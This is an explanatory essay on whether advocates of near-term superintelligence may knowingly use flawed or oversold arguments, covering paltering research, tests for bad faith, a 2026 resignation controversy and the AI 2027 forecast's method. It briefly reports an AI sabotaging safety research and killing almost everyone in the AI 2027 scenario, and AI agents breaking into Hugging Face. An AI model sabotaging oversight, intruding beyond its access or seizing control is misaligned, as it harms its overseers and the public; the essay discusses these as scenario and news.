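# Whether advocates of near-term superintelligence should knowingly use flawed arguments to persuade sceptics

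## What counts as knowingly using a flawed argument?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Forecasters disagree about when anyone will build it, and some people doubt that anyone will. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Forecasters often sum up a timeline by its median year, the year by which they think arrival is 50% likely.

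Forecasters' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) can change a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and was December 2030 in January 2026. His colleague Eli Lifland's median in January 2026 was January 2035. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a level just short of superintelligence.

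Advocates of near-term superintelligence try to convince others that it is likely soon, but they have quite different aims. Some want to warn the public or win regulation. The AI Futures Project, for instance, argues that people should prepare for superintelligence soon even though nobody can confidently name the year. Other advocates welcome the technology, and some of them sell it.

Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it is as dangerous or as powerful as advocates say. A person can hold one of these doubts without the others. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, was about a decade away, but also called AI self-improvement uniquely dangerous.

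Many advocates think the future of humanity depends on persuading sceptics in time. This raises the question of whether they may use an argument that is persuasive but that they know is flawed.

### Why a bad argument can have a true conclusion

A flawed argument has a false or unsupported premise, or premises that do not support its conclusion. For example: "Experts once said that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, and they were wrong. Experts now say that superintelligence is impossible, so they are wrong again." The same reasoning would prove that perpetual motion machines are possible, because experts say they are impossible too. Superintelligence may still arrive for other reasons. A sceptic who refutes this argument removes one reason to believe that it will, but does not learn whether the other reasons are good.

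This tempts a speaker who is already sure of the conclusion. Suppose an advocate became sure through long technical reasoning and now has five minutes with a sceptical official. The argument about flight takes one minute. The advocate thinks the official will leave with a true belief, and may not feel like a deceiver.

But the official also comes to believe that the argument was a good reason to accept the conclusion, and the advocate knows it wasn't. That belief can do damage even if the conclusion is true. An official who is persuaded that superintelligence is near by a chart the advocate knows is wrong may later rely on the chart, and so plan for the wrong year or fund the wrong precaution.

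### From lying to honest error

Speakers can mislead an audience to very different degrees. The examples here are invented.

| Practice | Example | What the speaker believes | What the audience comes to believe | Does the speaker hide the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | "Every expert we surveyed expects superintelligence by 2030," from a campaigner who knows that half did not | The statement is false | The statement is true | Yes |
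| Paltering | A buyer asks whether a model can do research unaided. The salesman, who knows that it cannot, replies: "It beat doctoral students on a research exam" | The exam result is true, but the answer to the question is no | The model can do research unaided | Yes |
| Overselling | "Superintelligence will be here by 2030," from an advocate who puts the chance at 40% | Arrival by 2030 is less likely than not | Arrival by 2030 is nearly certain | Yes, if the advocate is aware of the gap |
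| Selective emphasis | A talk covers five tests on which AI improved fast and skips three on which it stalled | Each result shown is true, and the full record is mixed | The record points one way | Yes, by leaving out the rest |
| Borrowed premise | "China is racing to build superintelligence, so we need a treaty," from a campaigner who doubts the race, to a senator who believes in it | The conclusion is right, the premise doubtful | The campaigner accepts the premise too | Yes, though "if you think China is racing" would reveal it |
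| Simplification for a lay audience | "AI learns from examples, a little as a child does" | The comparison is rough but does not mislead on the point at issue | Roughly what a full account would teach | No, and the speaker supplies the detail on request |
| Honest error | A forecaster publishes a timeline that rests on an unnoticed programming mistake | The calculation is sound | The calculation is sound | No, because the forecaster does not know of it |

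Whether a misleading statement is a lie or paltering depends on whether the speaker believes it. On the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone something they believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not actually be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is convinced that the comrade is somewhere else, so he is lying, even though the comrade turns out to be there. A campaigner who invents a secret breakthrough at an AI company is also lying, even if the company happens to have made one.

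Paltering means using true statements to create a belief that one knows to be false. It isn't lying under the traditional definition, because the palterer believes every word, though some philosophers count any statement made in order to deceive as a lie. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser define a lie as a combination of deceptive intent, an inaccurate message and a harmful effect. An advocate convinced that a falsehood will help save its audience could therefore deny having lied by denying the harm, which the traditional definition doesn't require. But Schauer and Zeckhauser hold that conduct short of lying can be just as questionable morally. They also use "paltering" broadly, to include exaggeration and selective reporting. The narrower sense is more useful for sorting arguments about AI, because it excludes exaggerations, which are usually untrue as stated.

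Overselling means stating a claim with more confidence or precision than one's evidence supports. It is hard to detect from outside because an observer has to know how confident the speaker is. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes how some statements by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sound like a probability above 50% ("we expect"), while others suggest a different level of confidence. A reader who sees only one statement cannot tell whether it oversells, undersells or accurately reports the company's view.

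A speaker who uses selective emphasis says only true things but picks them to give the audience a one-sided picture. Every speaker has to leave things out, so omission alone proves little. A fair test is whether the missing facts would change the listener's mind on the point at issue. If the speaker knows that the resulting picture is false, they are paltering.

A borrowed premise is one that the audience accepts and the speaker does not, which the speaker uses to argue for their own conclusion. Debaters often do this without misleading anyone, because they make clear that the premise is the other side's, usually by introducing it with "if".

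Advocates may simplify a forecast by telling one vivid, specific story, which is easier to follow than a probability distribution but less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview about a scenario he co-wrote, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely. A writer who labels the story as one path among many isn't hiding anything from readers.

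A flawed argument is an honest mistake only while the speaker is unaware of the flaw. The AI Futures forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) acknowledges that they had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had been assuming one thing while their published materials implied another. It also says that they might have chosen parameters with an unconscious bias towards their existing views. If they had noticed the ambiguity and kept quiet, presenting the same dates would have been worse than a mistake. A speaker who suspects a flaw and deliberately avoids checking is harder to classify, because that speaker does not quite believe that the argument is flawed.

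### How speakers and listeners judge a palter

The standard experiments on paltering are the two pilot studies and six experiments on negotiation in *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016). The paper opens with President Bill Clinton's statement in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The statement was true because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months before.

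People recognise paltering once someone defines it. In the first pilot study, 100 online participants sorted nine deceptive acts into palters, lies and silent omissions, and got an average of 7.9 right. In the second, 52% of 184 executives on a negotiation course said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies. About a third regarded their own palters as honest, but only 5% regarded their lies as honest.

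Participants also gave up expected profit to avoid lying. In the first experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could either tell the truth or lie, while the other could either tell the truth or palter, by replying that the car ran smoothly and had just started in freezing weather. Lying gave an 80% chance of a sale and a cash bonus, paltering 60% and telling the truth 30%. Yet 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

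A face-to-face experiment tested whether palters work. Eighty students each tried to sell a plot of land that was worth far more for commercial use than for housing, and asked the buyer about commercial plans. The buyer, who worked with the experimenters, told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." On average, sellers would accept $53.6 million after hearing the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The difference between the palter and the lie was not statistically significant.

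Then the experimenters revealed the buyer's plans. This was exposure, in which the audience discovers that the speaker knew an argument was flawed or overstated or, in this simpler case, that an answer was misleading. On a seven-point scale of honesty, sellers gave truthful buyers 6.0, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3. Todd Rogers summarised the result to the Los Angeles Times (2016): when people find out, "they react as if you lied to them." The gap between palterers and liars was again not significant, although with 80 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

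Palterers judge their own conduct less harshly than the people they deceive do. In an online experiment with 258 people, those who played a paltering car seller rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while those who played the deceived buyer rated the seller at 2.5. The experimenters had told the buyers that the seller knowingly withheld the facts, which may have widened the gap. The gap was larger in a live negotiation between 98 pairs. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, and their counterparts, once informed, rated it at 2.8. But buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than their counterparts did, at 6.1 against 4.6. Part of the difference is thus ordinary self-flattery, and the extra part that came with paltering fell just short of statistical significance.

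The last experiment compared paltering in answer to a direct question with paltering unprompted. Participants in the seller's role judged themselves more harshly when the buyer had asked (2.7 versus 3.4), partly because they felt more obliged to disclose. Advocates who testify before legislators or talk to journalists are nearly always answering questions.

One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers. Many Co-Authors, a project that traces who collected the data for Gino's joint work, covers this paper on a page titled *Living #49*. There, three of the other four authors state that Gino helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth does not know. The survey percentages therefore deserve more caution than the experiments. All of the results are also limited because they come from one-off bargains over money, in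 which the experimenters always revealed the truth. Rogers and colleagues did not measure how often listeners discover a palter on their own, and nobody in the studies was arguing for a cause.

### "It is coming in 2028"

Suppose a legislator asks a forecaster when superintelligence will arrive. The forecaster's median year is 2030. Her modal year, the single most likely one, is 2028. Her full forecast might look like this:

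| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 18% | 30% |
| 2029 | 13% | 43% |
| 2030 | 10% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

The forecast's median and peak years differ because superintelligence cannot arrive before today but could take decades. That long tail makes the median later without moving the peak.

If she answers "It is coming in 2028", she oversells badly. By her own figures, there is an 18% chance that it arrives that year and a 70% chance that it still hasn't arrived when the year ends. She thinks the sentence, taken literally, is probably false, so saying it is close to lying. "It will be here by 2030" also oversells, since she gives that only a 53% chance.

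Suppose a forecaster answers a legislator's direct question by saying "The most likely year is 2028." The statement is true, and a statistician would understand it correctly, but the legislator will probably take it to mean that superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive by then. The forecaster is paltering, or misleading with a true statement, if she chose the words to create that impression, but she has made an honest error if the ambiguity never occurred to her.

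An honest answer need not be long or soothing. An advocate could tell a legislator "even odds by the end of 2030, but it could be much sooner or take decades", or "about a three in ten chance by the end of 2028", and the second may be more alarming than any vague warning. She should also mention any condition attached to her numbers. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, and a legislator is one of the few listeners who could make that assumption false.

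In practice, people confuse the modal year with the median. When Kokotajlo's group launched AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year and that his median had moved to 2028. Newspapers later compared the old modal year with newer medians anyway, and the AI Futures Project complained about it.

To use a flawed argument knowingly, a speaker must believe it is flawed and hide that belief while presenting the argument as sound. This excludes advocates who repeat a mistake in good faith, as well as those who say "this argument is weak, but I accept the conclusion for other reasons." The wording of an argument cannot settle whether someone is using it knowingly, because a forecaster who deliberately misleads people with an ambiguous claim and one who overlooks the ambiguity say the same words.

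## Do advocates of near-term superintelligence argue in bad faith?

An advocate who makes a bad argument may know that it is bad, may be honestly mistaken, or may sincerely believe it because the belief brings money, status or a sense of mission. Psychologists call the last of these motivated reasoning, in which people check welcome conclusions less strictly than unwelcome ones, usually without noticing.

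Advocates who engage in motivated reasoning believe their own arguments, so they are not arguing in bad faith. Critics who allege bad faith often offer only an incentive as proof, but an incentive is equally consistent with motivated reasoning, and also with the belief being true. For example, a vaccine maker profits when people believe that its vaccine works, and they may well be right.

### Tests for bad faith

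Four kinds of evidence help to tell the explanations apart.

| Evidence | If the advocate knows the argument is bad | If the advocate is honestly mistaken | If the advocate believes it because belief pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | More doubtful than the public ones | Match the public ones | Match the public ones |
| Personal costs | The advocate avoids them | The advocate accepts them if the belief demands it | The advocate finds reasons why no sacrifice is needed |
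| Earlier views | The claim appears once it is useful | The view has no particular link to the advocate's interests | The view drifts towards the interest after the interest arises |
| Response to correction | The advocate keeps using the argument, perhaps with audiences who missed the correction | The advocate drops or repairs it | The advocate disputes the correction or finds a new argument for the same conclusion |

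Private statements are the best evidence of bad faith, because people who are mistaken or engaged in motivated reasoning say the same things in private as in public. Personal sacrifices can show that advocates hold a belief sincerely, but not that it is true. Advocates' responses to correction are often the easiest evidence to observe, as when outsiders found errors in the AI 2027 forecast and the forecasters had to answer in public.

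The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a chief executive's warnings about AI are sincere, and the executive then repeats them just before selling shares. If sincere and cynical executives are both 80% likely to do that, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. The observer then finds a letter containing the same warning, written before the executive had any stake in AI. If 40% of sincere executives would have written such a letter and only 4% of cynical ones, the odds become ten to one in favour of sincerity. These numbers are invented, and in real disputes people disagree about the likelihoods.

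### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. She argued that social and financial pressures were leading people to expect advanced AI too soon.

One pressure was funding, because people who promise quick results raise more money. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. Another pressure was fear of rivals. If someone else is about to build a dangerous technology, an organisation can claim the resources and the moral right to build it first. Taylor compared this with the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that helped justify building more American ones, and with American alarm at Japan's Fifth Generation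 computer project.

She also thought the field punished doubters. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI techniques of the day could not produce general intelligence, and he recalled that colleagues in AI then did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticised deep learning half a century later, some researchers replied that he should propose an alternative, or make his case at scientific conferences rather than in magazines. Taylor pointed out that if critics must offer an alternative, nobody can say AGI is far away without first explaining how to build it.

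Secrecy made matters worse. Taylor described an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because, it said, publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. Outsiders could not check such a claim. A well-regarded person in the field had also discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments.

Despite her title, Taylor thought that most of the deception was hidden from the deceivers themselves, which makes it motivated reasoning rather than conscious lying. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected in the comments that "scam" and "lie" were the wrong words for honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. A writer who uses those words in effect accuses people of fraud, but when challenged has to defend only a claim about bias.

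Alexander's more damaging objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. If so, Taylor would have found her examples whether or not she was right, so by Bayes' theorem they should change nobody's mind. Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally compelling essay on the other side without lying, and that courts don't refuse to hear a case just because lawyers can argue for anything. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. That would have been a better test than either essay, because it could reveal pressure in both directions.

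Other commenters supplied some of the missing evidence. One wrote that long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers, many of whom feared a repeat of the "AI winters", when funders withdrew after earlier promises failed. The same commenter linked to statements by leading researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that AGI was a long way off. Another pointed out that a researcher who says "AGI is remote, but ordinary AI will be hugely useful" gets most of the benefits of hype without worrying about the dangers. One commenter proposed a compromise on secrecy, in which forecasters could publish their whole timeline and state what share of their reasons was private.

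Taylor's own essay contained mistakes. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton told her that she had quoted him slightly out of context, and she apologised and added a note linking to his reply. A reader also complained that the source she cited on the missile gap described failed intelligence and political manipulation, not quite the "lie" she had called it. Her response to Lipton is what one would expect after an honest mistake.

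Taylor ended her essay by noting with alarm that 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, or by 2029. Seven years later, that forecast looks much less foolish. Kokotajlo's median at the start of 2026 was about 2030. One commenter returned to the essay after six years to admit having badly underestimated AI, and said that its boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. The executives may still have reasoned badly, but anyone who dismissed their forecast because it suited them would have rejected a fairly good one.

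### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Sincerity became a national argument in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, but he did not call it fake. Their researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

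Coxon anticipated the charge of bad faith and denied in his posts that the fears were a "marketing stunt". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes his claim that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private.

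Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes him as calling the risk from present models low and saying he was worried about superintelligence produced by AI that improves itself.

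On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, described the three steps he proposed: give outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and then seek wider global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, agreed with him almost at once.

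The speed of that agreement made people suspicious. *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026), a column on the conservative American site PJ Media, called the campaign "anything but organic" and accused the companies of promoting their products, shutting out competitors and seeking protection from legal liability. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

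The accusers disagreed about the motive. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. PJ Media's columnist thought regulation would make the same leaders a protected cartel. If Trump was right that regulation would bankrupt them, the leaders were arguing against their own interests, which counts in favour of their sincerity.

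The timing is also less suspicious than it looked. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development in early June, and that Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a similar petition. Since the executives had already expressed these views publicly, a secret plan isn't needed to explain why they repeated them in September.

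Other critics made arguments that did not depend on a conspiracy. In Bode (2026), *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode called the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from a deadlier problem, the collapse of American public-interest regulation. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argued in Serazio (2026), *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, that the warnings could be sincere and still work as advertising. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he wrote, it can surely handle some work emails. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at the time. Serazio called the fears part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so he was describing an effect of the warnings and made no claim about what anyone believed.

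### Scott Alexander's case that the warnings are sincere

That autumn Alexander, who had defended believers in short timelines against Taylor in 2019, replied to the new charges. He called the stories about stock prices, distraction and regulatory capture clearly false, and gave three reasons.

He began with experts outside the companies, who he said are just as worried as those inside. He cited a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, turned to activism the same year.

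This is good evidence against a plot to raise share prices, since a professor with no shares gains nothing from one. It is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning. A commenter on Taylor's essay had already pointed out that universities and think tanks also profit when a technology seems dangerous, because people come to them for advice. Alexander describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, which is accurate only after his resignation. But Hinton's record still suggests he is sincere, because he was publicly saying in 2018 that AGI was nowhere near, then changed his mind and gave up his job to say so.

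Alexander also listed people who had left AI companies at a financial cost. When Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thought that Coxon had probably given up millions too, but that is harder to establish. Coxon spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and, according to Bode, only four months at Anthropic. Companies commonly release employees' shares over several years, so he may have owned few Anthropic shares when he left. He did give up whatever he would have earned by staying at Anthropic, which was about to go public, and he said that he was leaving the industry altogether. He probably did make a real financial sacrifice, but its size is not publicly known.

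Alexander's best argument is that the company leaders who now warn about AI did so before they had AI companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in the field, and later gave $10 million to safety research. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and called for governments to regulate it.

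Nobody in 2013 could have been preparing for a share sale in 2026, so the early statements refute the theory that these men invented the danger to sell a product. Alexander himself accuses Altman of having lied constantly to colleagues at OpenAI, so the early statements are especially useful in Altman's case, because they predate the company and do not depend on trusting him now.

Early expressions of concern do not settle whether money has since affected the details of a leader's views. Someone who sincerely feared superintelligence in 2015 could have persuaded himself by 2026 that his own company is the safest one to build it. Coxon made nearly this complaint about Anthropic, saying that its staff understand the risks but feel compelled to race in case someone less careful wins. Early concern about the danger is also little evidence of whether a leader's current forecast of when superintelligence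 will arrive is honest.

Finally, Alexander argued that these would be incredibly stupid as corporate plots. The immediate consequences support him, because a marketing department would hardly choose them. Within a day or so of Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani reported. Within a week, the president was attacking the companies' leaders.

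Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the American government to consider exempting AI companies from antitrust law so that they could agree on safety standards. This part of his plan gives the capture theory more support, because rivals could use such an exemption to stop competing. But they would also need one to slow down together legally, so the request is about as likely from a sincere company as from a cynical one. The offer of desks and access badges to outside evaluators is more informative, because a company with something to hide would be less likely to make it.

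Even if all three of Alexander's points are correct, they do not count against Serazio's claim. A warning can help sell a product even if nobody planned it that way, just as a doctor's sincere warning about a disease can help sell a drug.

### Sincere but wrong

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained that the debate had only two sides, one believing that the danger was real and imminent and the other that the people warning about it were running a "psyop". They thought hardly anyone considered that the warnings might be sincere, mistaken and bad for AI safety. In their view, both sides assumed that the people raising the alarm were geniuses, and disagreed only about whether they were good or evil.

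Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution, but reject the arguments that it threatens human extinction. They do not think the September warnings were coordinated. They wrote that the safety community was already on edge and eager to talk to journalists, so its members all reacted at once when Coxon gave them a newsworthy event. The public was also shocked to learn that executives who put a high probability on catastrophe were still racing to build the technology.

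Narayanan and Kapoor conceded a good deal to the people they were criticising. They agreed that governments spend far too little on rare disasters, and gave the example of a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory pandemic and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments largely ignored it, and after COVID they still funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor said it was hard not to sympathise with those who want to "ratchet up the rhetoric" about AI. They also thought that Amodei's fear of a swarm of AI agents taking over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months deserved study, although they found it somewhat hyperbolic.

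Their evidence that the warnings do harm is mostly about public attention. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, but this made far fewer headlines than Coxon's resignation. Extinction is a visceral subject, and hacks are in the news every day. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue, so public attention to AI is scarce.

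That shows which story journalists preferred, but not that extinction took attention away from the hacks, which had failed to hold the public's interest for weeks before Coxon said anything. Amodei used the Hugging Face attack as one of his main reasons for slowing down, so the extinction story may have brought new attention to the hack. The history of pandemic warnings is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because governments ignored those warnings even though they were sober and well supported. Still, their basic point about sincerity holds, because everything Alexander said about sacrifices and early statements could be true of people who are wrong.

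The engineer Jake Gold makes a related complaint about numbers in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argues that when an alignment lead says "10%", journalists and the public assume that it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Hubinger said that he "personally" thought so and gave only a lower bound. He would have been overselling the figure if he had presented it as a measurement. The alternative is to say that AI "could" kill everyone. A person might say that whether they thought the probability was one in ten or one in ten million, so it gives a sceptic less to disagree with.

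### Why able people make weak arguments

Sceptics have incentives too. Trump has promoted Stargate, a $500 billion venture to support AI development, and has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Jensen Huang, who has called the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells chips that would be less needed if AI development slowed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is not worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A critic who thinks Amodei's shares discredit his warnings should apply the same reasoning to Huang's reassurances.

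Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of teachers and students at Boston University, applied the idea of motivated reasoning to both sides. They thought Musk, Altman and Amodei were more likely to have come to believe their own hype than to be lying in their grand predictions. But most of their essay was about AI's critics, especially academics, writers and artists, whose income and status the technology threatens.

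According to Kumar and colleagues, bad arguments against AI can spread even if nobody believes they are bad. Frightened or angry critics can find them in newspapers and on social media, where people gain attention by telling others what they want to hear. The arguments then spread to people with no personal stake, partly because it is reasonable to trust one's friends and partly because opposing AI shows which side one is on. Anyone who questions a popular criticism risks being attacked by allies.

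Kumar and colleagues' clearest example is the energy used by chatbots. Critics often say that a query uses about ten times as much electricity as a Google search did in 2019. The group accepts the comparison but points out that both amounts are tiny. By their figures, a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes a year, roughly 1,300 times as much. A critic who knows this but quotes only the tenfold difference to make a person's chatbot use sound ruinous is paltering, while one who has never looked up the average American's emissions is making an honest mistake, though perhaps one that suits their argument. The group takes the long-term growth of data centres more seriously, and says that nobody knows whether AI's eventual effect on emissions will be good or bad.

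The same process can easily happen among people who fear superintelligence. They also have friends who agree with them, writers who supply them with arguments, and a reason not to criticise a weak argument if doing so would help the other side. Kumar and colleagues add that showing why somebody finds an argument attractive does not refute it. Professors may attack chatbots because chatbots threaten their profession, but they also know a lot about education. Kumar and colleagues reject making every available criticism of AI in the hope that one persuades people, because they expect criticisms that fail under scrutiny to backfire.

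### Has anyone admitted to it?

None of the advocates in the 2026 dispute publicly defended using arguments they knew to be flawed. This is weak evidence that none of them uses such arguments, since anyone misleading the public would have good reason not to say so. The commenter who returned to Taylor's essay six years later came closest to defending the practice, writing that at the crudest level it had been correct in 2019 to use "whatever hyperbolic words" would get people to take AI more seriously. But the commenter was a former doubter admitting that the boosters had been right about AI's importance, and complained about their bad arguments in the same comment.

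Some of the warnings were still overstated. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is about four years away. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, but Hubinger's own figure covered the next ten years, and he may think the chance by 2030 is much smaller. Coxon's claim was also too broad, because he complained in the same series of posts that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. Both men were writing short posts on social media, where people are often careless, and nothing they wrote suggests that they noticed the discrepancies.

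A convincing charge of bad faith would need evidence such as an internal message in which an executive dismisses a danger that he describes to the public as grave. Trump, Sacks and the columnists produced no such evidence and relied on what the executives stood to gain. Coxon reported that executives sounded more frightened in private than they admitted publicly. He is a single witness who named nobody, but his account, unlike the accusers' case, is about what the executives said.

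## What happened when flaws were found in the AI 2027 forecast?

Outsiders can rarely inspect the reasoning behind a forecast of superintelligence, so arguments about overselling tend to become arguments about motives. AI 2027 is an exception because the forecasters published their model and its code. A critic examined both in detail, and the two sides argued publicly about the findings for months.

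On 3 April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues released *AI 2027*, a story about an American company called OpenBrain. Early in 2027 OpenBrain's AI becomes able to do nearly all the company's coding, and China steals a copy. The AI then takes over OpenBrain's research and designs its own successors, which are superintelligent by December. When staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and keep control of the AI. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending that depended less on luck, but had trouble making one realistic.

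Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and the authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Scott Alexander, the blogger who later defended the sincerity of AI warnings, helped the forecast reach this audience by rewriting the drafts to make them more engaging. But the authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they published five research supplements, one of which forecast when AI would automate coding.

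### How the team forecast a date

The supplement forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The team thought superintelligence could follow within about a year, because such an AI would speed up research. They estimated the time between the two by guessing how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then dividing by how much AI would speed them up. If people would need three years and AI made them five times as fast, the step would take about seven months.

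For the first stage, the team relied on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the curve puts its success rate at 80% for tasks that take people 15 minutes, the model's 80% time horizon is 15 minutes, even if the model finishes such tasks in seconds.

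METR estimates that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025. Forecasters who extend this trend must still decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, while fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. The data could not settle this, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real research. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and was working at METR when he recorded the interview, also pointed out that the human times come from people who succeeded, so a task that only one person in 10,000 can do in an hour still counts as a one-hour task.

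The team built two versions of the model. The simpler one extended the time horizon trend until it reached the chosen threshold. The team preferred the other, which started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added estimates for the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the job. Both assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development.

### A curve that reaches infinity

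In the simpler version, Lifland gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow exponentially, with each doubling taking the same amount of time. He gave another 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth. Most of the criticism was about the faster-growth curve.

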